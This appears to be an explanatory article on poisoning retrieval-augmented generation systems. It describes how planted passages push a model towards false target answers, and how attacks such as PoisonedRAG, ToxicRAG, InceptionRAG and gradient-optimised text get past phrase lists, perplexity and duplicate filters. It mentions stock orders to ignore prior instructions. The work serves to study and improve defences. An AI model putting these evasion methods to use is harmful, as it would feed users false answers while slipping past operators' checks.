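# Poisoned passages written to evade pattern-based detection in retrieval-augmented generation

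## How does a poisoned passage change an answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages when it receives a question, and a language model uses them to write the answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces RAG to researchers at Facebook (now Meta), who introduced it in 2020. They wanted to supply facts that were missing from a model's training data or had changed since, and so reduce hallucination, which is plausible but false output. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use some form of RAG, as do assistants that answer questions from a company's own files.

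Retrieval-augmented generation puts part of a system's knowledge in a document store, and many stores accept text from people the operator does not know. Anyone who can add a document can therefore try to steer an answer without changing the model. A text added for this purpose is called a poisoned passage. The attacker wants the system to give a particular false answer (the target answer) to a particular question (the target question). Operators try to keep such passages out with filters, many of which look for surface features such as known phrases, repetition or odd wording, but language models can now write poisoned passages with few of these features.

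### From document to answer

The Varnholt Clock Museum, an invented example, opened in 1911. A RAG system for tourists has collected the long page about the museum's history from its website.

The system first splits the page into chunks, pieces of limited length that it stores and retrieves as single units. According to Mu and colleagues, a long chunk makes its main point harder to pick out from the surrounding material, while a short one can cut a thought in half. A hundred words is a common choice for Wikipedia text. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that the success of poisoning is highly sensitive to chunk size.

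An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together. When a visitor asks "When did the Varnholt Clock Museum open?", the system turns the question into a vector as well and scores every chunk against it:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a chunk, f_Q and f_T are the models that produce their vectors, and Sim measures how close the vectors are, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k; most of the experiments below use k = 5. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each of these chunks in more detail and reorders the list. The system then puts the remaining chunks and the question in one prompt, and the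 language model uses the chunks to write an answer. If the five chunks include the one with the museum's opening date, the model answers the visitor's question with "1911".

Suppose someone adds a page to a local-history wiki that the system also collects, and the page gives the opening year as 1874. None of the steps above checks whether either date is true. The similarity score measures what a text is about, and the true and false sentences are about the same thing. The false passage may even score higher, because the museum's own chunk also mentions the architect and the café. That chunk might score 0.71, while a short passage on the opening alone scores 0.84. With one such passage in the store, the model receives both dates and may follow either. With five, all scoring above 0.71, the true chunk drops out of the top five and the model doesn't receive the correct date, 1911.

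### Two conditions, and a passage in two parts

Most later work on this kind of poisoning starts from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025). *PoisonedRAG* treats the attack as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the set of added texts that maximises the share of target questions for which the model returns the target answer, given the k texts the retriever picks from the enlarged store. This is hard to solve directly because the attacker usually cannot see inside the language model and the computation would be very large. The paper therefore derives two conditions that each passage has to meet.

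A poisoned passage meets the retrieval condition if it is among the top k passages retrieved for the target question. It meets the generation condition if a language model gives the target answer when the passage is its only context. A passage that meets this condition is more likely to produce the target answer when the context also includes other texts.

The conditions can conflict. A copy of the museum question would rank at the top but contain no date, while a paragraph about 1874 might rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore build the passage P by joining two parts end to end, P = S ⊕ I. A language model writes I, a short text that carries the false claim, and the attacker keeps it once a test model shown only I gives the target answer. S is meant to get the whole passage retrieved.

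Their comparisons with simpler attacks show what each part contributes. On Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of factual questions with a store drawn from Wikipedia, copies of the question alone filled the top five every time, but the system gave the target answer for only 3% of questions. The generated text alone raised this to 69%, with about half of the added passages retrieved, and the two parts together reached 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the generated text alone reached 100%, so adding the retrieval part could not raise the rate. Retrieval seems to depend a good deal on what else is in the store. When Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the retrieval part from the NQ passages, 93% were still retrieved, though the store held only 24,295 documents and the system retrieved ten passages rather than five.

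### What the attacker knows

*PoisonedRAG* assumes a fairly limited attacker, who chooses the question to target and the answer the system should give, and can add a few texts to the store. The attacker cannot read the store, inspect or query the language model, or change the user's question. The attacker could add texts by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, running a website that the system crawls, or using an employee's access to a company's files. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

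Versions of the attack differ in the attacker's access to the retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither see the retriever's parameters nor query it, so S is the target question itself, on the reasoning that no text is more similar to the question. A passage about the museum would open with the visitor's question, word for word, and then give the false date. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed from the released code that the attack puts the question in front of every passage it inserts. The verbatim question is easy to look for, and it appears in many of the poisoned passages researchers have used to test their filters. It doesn't have to come first, since the attack still succeeded on 96% of NQ questions when the order of the parts was reversed.

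In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a published retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. S again starts as the question, but the attacker now swaps words to bring the whole passage closer to the question, using gradients to estimate how each swap would change the similarity score. The attacker still has no access to the language model's parameters, so some researchers call this gray-box access.

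Both versions assume that the attacker knows how the user will phrase the question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question, the black-box version's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, a set built from Bing search data. *Confundo* (2026), which presents a newer attack, reports that even slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of earlier methods.

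### How often it works

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of three datasets, added five poisoned passages per question, retrieved five texts for each question, and had Google's PaLM 2 answer.

| Dataset | Clean texts in the store | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
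|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

Later papers repeat this paper's figure of roughly 90% success from five poisoned passages among millions. Across eight language models, the black-box version of the attack never fell below 88%. The result also held on a store of 21 million Wikipedia chunks. The size of the store gives little protection because a poisoned passage competes only with the few texts that are close to the same question.

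The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because the system retrieved only five texts and the attacker had added five passages. On NQ, 96% of the retrieved texts were poisoned. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead, poison made up about a tenth of the context, and black-box success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for an attack.

Results vary more in independent reruns. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, used the released passages against Llama-3-8B, a small open model. On HotpotQA, one passage per question produced the target answer for 60 of 100 questions, and five passages produced it for 96. On NQ, the counts were 64 and 92. They also showed the model one poisoned passage at a time. For 91 of the 92 successes on NQ, at least one passage produced the target answer by itself. Extra passages seem to work mainly by crowding out true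 ones and giving the attack more chances to succeed, and rarely by acting together.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports lower rates for the black-box attack, at 62% on NQ and 81% on both HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Adding more texts with the correct answer to the NQ store reduced the rate to 11%. A fact about an obscure museum that appears on only one page is thus a much easier target than a fact repeated on hundreds of pages.

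Some of the spread in success rates comes from how researchers count successes. *PoisonedRAG* counts one whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the output, so "some sources say 1874, but the museum opened in 1911" would count. The paper checked this method against a manual reading of the answers and found small differences, such as 97% against 92% for GPT-4 on NQ. Dahal and Xiong found a large difference on HotpotQA with one passage, where 60 of 100 answers contained the target string but a second language model, acting as judge, found that only 35 of those endorsed the false claim. The judge was unsure about 9 of the 100 answers. Even with a clean store, 17 of the 100 answers contained the target string. Zhang and colleagues used a model as judge from the start, which may explain part of the gap between their rates and the original ones.

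### Where a detector can stand

A filter at ingestion checks each document before it enters the store. There is time for slow checks, such as comparing the document with everything already stored, and the filter can also use information about the source. Users' future questions are not available at this stage, so the filter cannot check whether a passage repeats the wording of one of them.

A filter that runs between retrieval and generation has access to the question and the handful of passages retrieved for it. The false museum passage is now next to the true one, so a filter can look for the contradiction between 1874 and 1911. But the user is waiting, so the check has to be fast. On a desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured less than a millisecond per question for a check for near-duplicates and more than seven seconds for a check for contradictions between passages. Some filters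 drop single passages. Others make the system decline to answer, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer.

Once the system has generated an answer, a detector can also use that answer and, if the operator runs the model, the model's internal signals from generating it. The detector can trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it, so that the operator can delete the passage. But the visitor will already have read the wrong date unless the system holds the answer back during the check.

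Research covers these positions unevenly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker begins by planting content in the store, but only 4 of the defence papers describe defences that act first at the store.

### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each passage a suspicion score and block it if the score is above a cut-off, called the deployed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a detector scores five passages about the museum. The two poisoned passages get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The detector blocks one poisoned passage and lets the other through, so its miss rate, the share of poisoned passages let through, is 1 in 2, or 50%. It also blocks the clean passage that scored 0.6, so its false-positive rate,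 the share of clean passages wrongly blocked, is 1 in 3, or 33%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. For example, two poisoned and three clean passages make six pairs. If the poisoned passage scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

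Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the detector block nothing. Its miss rate rises to 100%, but its AUROC stays at 0.83. The same happens with real detectors. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages to the length of clean ones and ran their own trained detector on them. Its AUROC was 0.953, but at its deployed threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With the threshold moved to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%.

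Even a low false-positive rate can flag many harmless texts in a large collection. At ingestion, a 1% rate on the NQ store would flag about 27,000 harmless texts, while five poisoned texts are enough to attack a question. The actual rate may also differ from the one the operator sets. Kumar and Sahaym tuned DRS, a published outlier detector, to flag 1% of clean passages, but it flagged about 10% of them across four collections.

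The attack success rate can be high even when a filter has a low miss rate. If a filter misses 20% of poisoned passages and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and one is often enough for the attack to succeed. Passages from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so real misses probably cluster and the true figure will differ.

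## What do pattern-based detectors look for, and what do they catch?

A pattern-based detector applies fixed rules or thresholds to surface features of a text, such as the phrases in it, how often they repeat, whether the document store already holds the same text, and how predictable the wording is. None of these features shows whether a claim is true, such as whether a museum opened in 1911 or 1874. Each check can catch a poisoned passage only if the attack noticeably affects the feature it measures.

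### Lists of phrases

Phrase lists target prompt injection, where the attacker's text contains orders for the language model. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a typical filter. It first undoes simple disguises by converting unusual characters to standard ones, collapsing extra spaces, and decoding Base64 and URL encoding, which turn readable words into strings of other characters. It then searches the result with regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for small variations in wording, and with rules that look for certain keywords close together. The patterns cover orders to ignore earlier instructions, play a different role, and reveal the system prompt.

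Matching text against a list of phrases is fast enough to use at web scale. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases, because learned detectors and perplexity checks would have needed too much computation. They found 31,206 matches and, after review, confirmed 15,387 as real injections. Many of the others came from tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Only 43% of the matches from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied most of them, were real. An operator whose document store includes security manuals can expect similar false alarms.

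Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections, so a fairly short list of patterns can catch many of the injections that attackers copy from one another. But the search could only find injections that contained one of its phrases, so the 95% figure excludes those worded differently.

A phrase list also depends on the attacker giving an order. A passage that only states that the museum opened in 1874 contains nothing for the list to match. The passages Zou and colleagues generated are of this kind.

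### Repetition, length and formatting

Other rules flag long runs of capital letters, repeated sentences, or text hidden from human readers. Hidden text is common in real injections. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of their cases in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata, and many of the rest used tricks like near-zero font sizes. A system that stores only a page's visible text removes these injections without having to detect them.

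Repetition and length are less reliable signals, although they can appear to work very well on research data. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. In four of them, the poisoned passages contained the same fragment two to ten times. In another, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words while the clean chunks all had 100, so word count alone reached an AUROC of 0.999. Kumar and Sahaym also checked the data behind another defence and found the target question, word for word, in all 500 poisoned texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones. A rule that flags any text containing the exact question would have separated the two groups perfectly, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the question.

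### Exact and near duplicates

Attackers often add several passages per question, and some might simply repeat the same passage. An exact-duplicate filter removes such copies by computing a hash, a short string derived from the text, for every text in the store and keeping only one text per hash. Zou and colleagues tested this with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and the attack success rate stayed the same on all three datasets for both versions of the attack. GPT-4 had written each passage separately, and a difference of even one comma gives a text a new hash.

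A near-duplicate filter can catch copies with small edits because it compares the vectors of two texts and flags the pair if they are very close. But legitimate collections also contain near-duplicates, such as reprinted articles and successive versions of one document. Kumar and Sahaym's duplicate check, which combined hashes with vector similarity, flagged 3.9% of clean passages across four collections.

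Detectors can also look for the reverse, a passage that shares unusually few words with the others retrieved for the same question. *ADMIT* (2025), which presents an attack on fact-checking systems that use RAG, tested this idea with one poisoned passage among nine clean ones. ROUGE-1, which scores how many single words two texts have in common, did not distinguish the poisoned passages from the clean ones, presumably because a text that has to be retrieved for a claim uses much the same words as other texts about it.

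### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text x of n tokens, *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) gives the usual formula:

ppl(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}))

Here p(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. Suppose a model gives the four words of "It opened in 1911" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −1.61, −0.69 and −4.61, which average −2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or about 10. If the last word were "teapot", with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be 100. If it were "1874", a model with no training data about the museum would give it roughly the same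 probability as "1911", and the perplexity would still be about 10.

To turn this into a filter, an operator scores a sample of clean texts and sets a threshold near the top of their range. Kumar and Sahaym used GPT-2, a small, old language model, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean passages. In use, the filter flagged 0.3% of clean passages. It took about half a second per question on a desktop processor, far slower than the duplicate check.

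A perplexity filter is suited to catching attacks in which a program swaps tokens to raise some score without keeping the text readable. *Machine Against the RAG* presents such an attack, in which one added document makes the system refuse to answer a question. When scored with Llama-2-7B, about 680 of these documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for 250 clean documents. The paper reports an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.05, but the added documents had higher perplexity, so the sign is probably reversed and the AUROC would be about 0.95.

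Perplexity filters do much worse on fluent poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran their GPT-2 filter on the NQ passages that Zou and colleagues released, and it missed all of them, despite an AUROC of 0.773. It missed only 6% of the medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym built themselves from a template of the same attack. A perplexity filter's measured miss rate can therefore depend on who wrote the test passages.

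*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), which studies an attack that degrades answers without causing outright refusals, shows one reason a perplexity threshold is hard to set. Clean NQ passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, because ordinary web and encyclopaedia text includes lists, odd names and broken formatting. The poisoned passages clustered around 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.548, close to chance. On FiQA, a finance question set, a filter for high perplexity missed all of the poisoned passages, and a filter for unusually low perplexity would have removed the most reliable clean ones.

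*ADMIT* reports an AUROC of 0.23, which is worse than chance because the clean passages tended to score as less natural than the poisoned ones. Zou and colleagues also found that a threshold low enough to catch most of their poison would flag a large share of clean texts. Both papers say they computed their scores with OpenAI's cl100k_base, but cl100k_base only splits text into tokens and gives no probabilities. The tests with GPT-2 and Llama-2 are better evidence because it is unclear which model produced the scores in these two papers.

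*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes a variant that splits each passage in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, on the theory that perplexity varies more within a poisoned passage than within a clean one. The filter flags a passage if the difference falls outside the range seen in clean texts. It also checks the passage's similarity to the question. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt this filter, it missed 19% of the released poisoned NQ passages and flagged about 10% of clean ones. Much of its success depended on the target question at the front of each poisoned passage.

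### The Evaluation Agent

Some newer systems combine surface rules with checks of other kinds. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built one called the Evaluation Agent, which scores the retrieved passages and the answer, and flags the result if the combined score is too low. Its poison detector looks at five signals in each passage:

1. phrases that override instructions or announce a contradiction;
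2. odd structure, such as too many capitals or suspicious repetition;
3. contradiction between the first and second halves of the passage;
4. contradiction between the passage and the others retrieved with it;
5. distance between the passage's vector and the average vector of the retrieved set.

Only the first two are surface rules. The agent uses a natural language inference (NLI) model for the third and fourth, which estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The fifth uses an embedding model. The agent therefore does much more than match phrases, although the paper still describes it as detection from surface signals.

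The detector turns the five signals into a poison probability for each passage. It then averages these probabilities, with more weight on passages that are closer to the question, to get one value P for the whole set. P enters the Trust Index:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how far the retrieved passages support the generated answer, according to the NLI model, and C measures how well the passages agree with one another. All three values lie between 0 and 1, and the agent flags the answer if T is below 0.5. The full index is available only after generation because F depends on the answer, but an operator can use the poison detector alone before then.

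Giri and colleagues gave P the smallest weight because they trusted its rules least and wanted few false alarms. That created a problem, since even certain poison could lower T by no more than 0.25. Suppose the language model ignores a poisoned passage and answers from a clean one, so that F is 0.8, C is 0.7 and P is 0.9. Then T = 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59, and the agent raises no alarm. They therefore added a dampener, a factor that multiplies T when P is above 0.70:

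d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70)/0.30

At P = 0.9, the factor is 0.733, which lowers T to 0.43 and triggers the alarm. At P = 1, the factor reaches its minimum of 0.6.

The weights can also let through poisoned passages that agree with one another. F and C measure agreement, and five poisoned passages that all give 1874 agree with one another and support the answer "1874". If F and C are both 1, then even with the dampener T falls below 0.5 only when P is above about 0.96. The agent would therefore flag these passages only if they looked almost certainly poisoned on the five signals.

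#### Results by type of poison

The main tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. Giri and colleagues asked 50 questions with a clean document store and the same 50 after using simple rules to alter 30% of it. That gave 85 clean samples and 15 poisoned ones per run. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the answers.

| Type of poison | Change to the document | Recall | 95% interval |
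|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | adds an order to the model | 100% | 80–100% |
| Contradiction | adds a statement that contradicts the text | 53.3% | 30–75% |
| Subtle manipulation | adds false qualifiers or hedges | 20% | 7–45% |
| Entity swap | replaces a name or number | 0% | 0–20% |

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the agent flagged, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall. Changing 1911 to 1874 on the museum's own page would be an entity swap. It adds no command, no capitals and no second statement that contradicts the first. In the tests, P averaged 0.32 for entity swaps, well below the point where the dampener starts, and 0.99 for injected instructions.

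Each run had 15 poisoned samples, so 53.3% is 8 samples and 20% is 3. The intervals are wide, and the order of the middle two types could change in a larger test, though repeat runs gave similar numbers. An altered document that was not retrieved also counts as a miss, which may make the agent's recall look lower than it is. The larger limitation is that Giri and colleagues used rules to make all of the poison. They did not test passages written from scratch by a language model or optimised by an attacker, and they did not measure whether the poison changed the answers.

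In a run that mixed the four types, the agent caught 6 of the 15 poisoned samples and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, against 85% for a system that trusts everything. The poison detector alone caught 8 and raised 2 false alarms. The full index without the dampener caught only 2, so most of the combined system's detections depended on the dampener.

#### Other models and other data

The fixed cut-off of 0.5 suited Llama in particular. With Qwen 3.5 35B, another open model, the agent flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples, and its accuracy fell to 71%. Qwen tends to hedge and write longer answers, which lowers the NLI model's estimate of support even when the answer is correct. When Giri and colleagues fitted a separate cut-off for each model on clean samples, they got 0.71 for Llama and 0.43 for Qwen.

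The agent did poorly on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. It was right on 73% of samples, 12 percentage points below the system that trusts everything. The average trust scores of clean and poisoned samples differed by only 0.035, compared with 0.225 in the mixed run on TruthfulQA.

They also tried the agent on a coding assistant that retrieves from 40 rules about secure programming. It again caught every injected instruction, with few false alarms. It missed every contradiction and every subtle edit, such as a qualifier that makes an unsafe practice sound acceptable. It caught 58% of entity swaps, a higher share than on TruthfulQA, possibly because a changed identifier or value in a technical rule conflicts with other rules. But 71% of the alarms in the entity-swap test were false.

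The checks added 14.7 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, about 17 times as long as the RAG system takes by itself. Nearly all of the added time was spent running the NLI model, which compared up to 20 pairs of texts.

### Rules as a first check

Phrase rules need little compute by comparison. The operator can also see which words triggered an alarm and correct a rule that misfires. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, argues that the first check in a system should be fast, predictable and easy to inspect, since it runs on every request. A language model used for this check could itself be manipulated by the text it is checking. Corll's own detector is a small trained classifier, but the argument applies equally to fixed rules.

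*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tests a list of only five regular expressions. The researchers work at Ivo AI, which makes contract-review software, and they wrote the patterns from publicly known injection phrases before looking at any test data. The patterns flagged 0.29% of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 contracts in a public collection. Eleven trained detectors ran on the same contracts, and none did better than the patterns on both false alarms and detection. Several flagged most of the clean contracts.

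The patterns caught two of the nine kinds of instructions that Heimann and colleagues planted, or 22%. These were presumably the two that open with the stock order to ignore all previous instructions. Another kind words much the same order as a contract clause, as a party drafting an agreement would probably write it.

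## Why does matching fail on generated or optimised text?

An attacker who knows or guesses what a filter looks for can write the poison some other way. The case against signatures, meaning the phrases and surface features that a filter matches, has four steps:

1. A signature records how somebody built earlier poison.
2. Retrieval, and a passage's influence on the answer, depend mainly on what the passage means.
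3. One meaning has many wordings.
4. An attacker can therefore change the wording until the signature no longer matches, and the attack will still work.

A list of phrases taken from one version of a poisoned passage may match few other versions, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. A passage can state that the Varnholt Clock Museum opened in 1874, that it first admitted visitors in 1874, or that the town has had a clock museum since 1874. An embedding model will give all three sentences similar vectors, and a language model can take the same date from any of them. A passage with ten places where the writer can choose among three equivalent phrasings has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions.

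A fluent false passage can also contain nothing unusual. Giri and colleagues' agent missed entity swaps on TruthfulQA that changed only a name or a number.

Attackers can use generated or optimised text to evade pattern matching, but many don't. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, which shows that attackers often copy from one another. A phrase list will continue to catch these copies.

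CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one document per question, gives some direct evidence that rewording need not weaken an attack. Its document calls the true answer outdated and presents the false one as current. One version fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the filled-in template. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the two versions did about equally well on NQ, at 89% and 88%. After the researchers stored more texts that gave the correct answer, the template version fell to 14%, but the rewritten version only to 50%. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, also found the rewritten version stronger, at 73% against 47% on NQ with Llama-3-8B.

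### Text edited with gradients

Some attacks change the wording in a way that is easy to spot. HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses gradients to choose token swaps that raise a score, such as similarity to the target question. The white-box version of *PoisonedRAG* also swaps tokens this way. The score ignores grammar, and only a few of the thousands of tokens that could fill a position would fit the sentence, so the text reads as gibberish after enough replacements.

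*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) compares its attack with HotFlip on Quora, a dataset of similar questions. HotFlip's documents had high similarity scores but were so disorganised that perplexity easily separated them from the genuine top-ranked documents. The paper's method searches a continuous space instead of choosing among separate tokens, and perplexity could hardly distinguish its documents from genuine ones. The attack targets retrieval, so the result does not show that such text can also steer an answer.

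A more recent attack optimises for both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, assume an attacker with full access to the retriever and the language model. The attack swaps tokens to lower a combined loss:

L = (1 − α) · I · L_gen + α · L_ret

L_ret falls as the document becomes more similar to the question, and L_gen falls as the language model becomes more likely to give the target answer. I is 1 if the retriever returns the document and 0 otherwise, so influence on the answer counts only when the document is in the context. α balances the two aims, shifting weight towards the answer as the document's rank becomes more secure.

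This loss has no term for fluency, so the optimised tokens are likely to raise perplexity, though Wang and colleagues did not test the attack against a filter. They found that optimisation makes a single document much more effective. On NQ with Llama-3-8B, an unoptimised document succeeded for 50% of questions, compared with 72% for one optimised with an earlier gradient method and 92% for one optimised with Joint-GCG.

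Much of that gain depends on access to the language model that writes the answers. On MS-MARCO with a different retriever and Qwen2-7B writing the answers, unoptimised documents succeeded on 27% of questions, documents optimised for Llama-3-8B on 41%, and documents optimised for Qwen2-7B itself on 92%. With GPT-4o, a commercial model, optimisation added only two percentage points.

### Optimising for readable text

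An attacker can also make the search favour fluent text. In beam search, a program takes likely next tokens from a language model, scores the resulting partial texts, keeps the best few and extends them. Because each token is likely under the model, the text tends to have low perplexity. BEAST, a 2024 attack, works this way.

Low perplexity does not guarantee that a text makes sense. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, built a simple filter that uses GPT-4o to rate a text's readability from 0 to 5, and it easily caught BEAST's output. They then designed an attack that searches for text that scores well on both readability and similarity to the questions. A small open model supplies the readability score, so the attacker needs no access to the filtering model. The resulting documents can target a whole class of questions, such as all that mention a particular name.

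The researchers set each filter's threshold to catch 80% of the adversarial texts and measured how many clean MS-MARCO texts it flagged.

| Adversarial text | Clean texts flagged by a perplexity filter | Clean texts flagged by the readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

A filter that guessed at random would flag 80% of clean texts at this setting. On the new attack, the readability filter flagged 63.3% of them, only a little better than guessing. The perplexity filter did much better than guessing, so the readable documents still had somewhat unusual wording. An operator could not accept losing a sixth of a document store, but a perplexity score might still be useful alongside other evidence. All four percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the sample of clean texts was small.

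Requiring fluent text can also make an attack less effective. The paper cites a 2020 result by Morris and colleagues, in which attack success on several language tasks fell by more than 70% when adversarial texts had to be grammatical and keep the meaning of the originals. That result concerns edits to existing texts. An attacker who writes a new passage has more freedom, because the passage only has to be on the right subject and support the false answer.

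### Text written by prompting

Prompting a language model to write the passage is simpler than either kind of search. The attacker needs no gradients, and the text is fluent from the start. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a perplexity filter measures the probability another language model assigns to them, so generated text tends to have low perplexity. CPA-RAG and Confundo also use language models to write their poisoned passages.

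#### ToxicRAG

ToxicRAG uses one document per question and presents the false answer as an update. For the museum, the document would acknowledge that 1911 was long the accepted date, describe an invented discovery that changed it, and name several institutions that now supposedly accept 1874. The language model that wrote the document then answers the question from that document alone. If its response does not contain the false answer, the model revises the document.

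A document of this kind contains no instructions to the model, and there is only one per question, so a filter has no copies to find. A rule that flagged phrases about corrections would also flag real corrections, which museums and medical databases need to publish. Kumar and Sahaym make a similar point about several recent attacks that present false claims as legitimate restatements.

Across four small language models, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86–91% of NQ questions, 74–80% of HotpotQA questions and 61–63% of MS-MARCO questions. But Lu and colleagues used very small stores. For 100 target questions, the NQ store held 100 poisoned documents and 115–127 clean passages, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The MS-MARCO store, where success rates were lowest, held 9,139 clean passages, and the system retrieved poison for only 66% of questions.

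The rates also varied between runs. With the same language model, retriever and stated settings, success on NQ was 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each result comes from a single run.

The paper doesn't test any defence, so it doesn't measure how well ToxicRAG evades filters. When the attacker's model returns badly formatted output, the program inserts stock sentences and institution names from a fixed list. These could repeat across documents and leave a detectable trace.

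#### InceptionRAG

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false claim between two documents. For example, one might say that the Varnholt town library opened in 1874, and the other that the clock museum opened in the same year as the library. Neither document gives a date for the museum, but a language model that reads both can infer 1874. A filter that examines one document at a time cannot find the false answer in either, though it could still detect other unusual features.

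With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's commercial model, inference from the two linked documents alone produced the target answer for 42% of NQ questions. The full attack reached 88% by adding optimised endings that make the documents look more authoritative and strengthen the link between them. Finding these endings can take up to 25 queries to the live system per question, although successful attacks needed about two on average. An operator could therefore also look for the attacker in the query logs.

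The attack succeeded more often on models that are good at combining information. It worked on 88% of NQ questions with Gemini, but only 46% with Llama-2-7B. A more capable language model may be easier to mislead this way.

The researchers compared InceptionRAG with *PoisonedRAG*'s attack under five published filters. Each attack added two documents per question, and the system retrieved ten texts. The table shows the attack success rates on NQ.

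| Filter | What it looks for | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.3% | 88.0% |
| AVFilter | unusual attention patterns in the language model | 16.7% | 72.3% |
| MIS | contradictions between passages | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| RAGForensics | poison, as judged by a language model | 9.2% | 48.0% |
| FilterRAG | unusually frequent keywords | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| RAGDefender | groups of similar passages | 1.0% | 28.9% |

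InceptionRAG succeeded more often than the older attack under every filter, but every filter reduced its success rate. RAGDefender cut the rate by about two thirds. On HotpotQA, FilterRAG reduced the rate from 90.3% to 15.3%, possibly because the added documents made keywords unusually frequent.

The attacker also puts the target question at the top of each document, like a subject line, and adds its keywords at the end so that the system retrieves the document. Random identifiers and timestamps vary the endings to prevent an exact match with an earlier document, but the question is still there. A rule that searches for the user's question word for word would presumably catch these documents, but none of the five filters does this.

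### Deleting the question

*Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an October 2026 preprint by Kumar and Sahaym, measures how much filters depend on the presence of the target question in a poisoned passage. The researchers ran a set of filters twice on the NQ passages that Zou and colleagues had released. In one run, each passage began with the target question, as in the original attack. In the other, they deleted only the question. The retriever returned 99% of the passages with the question and 93% without it.

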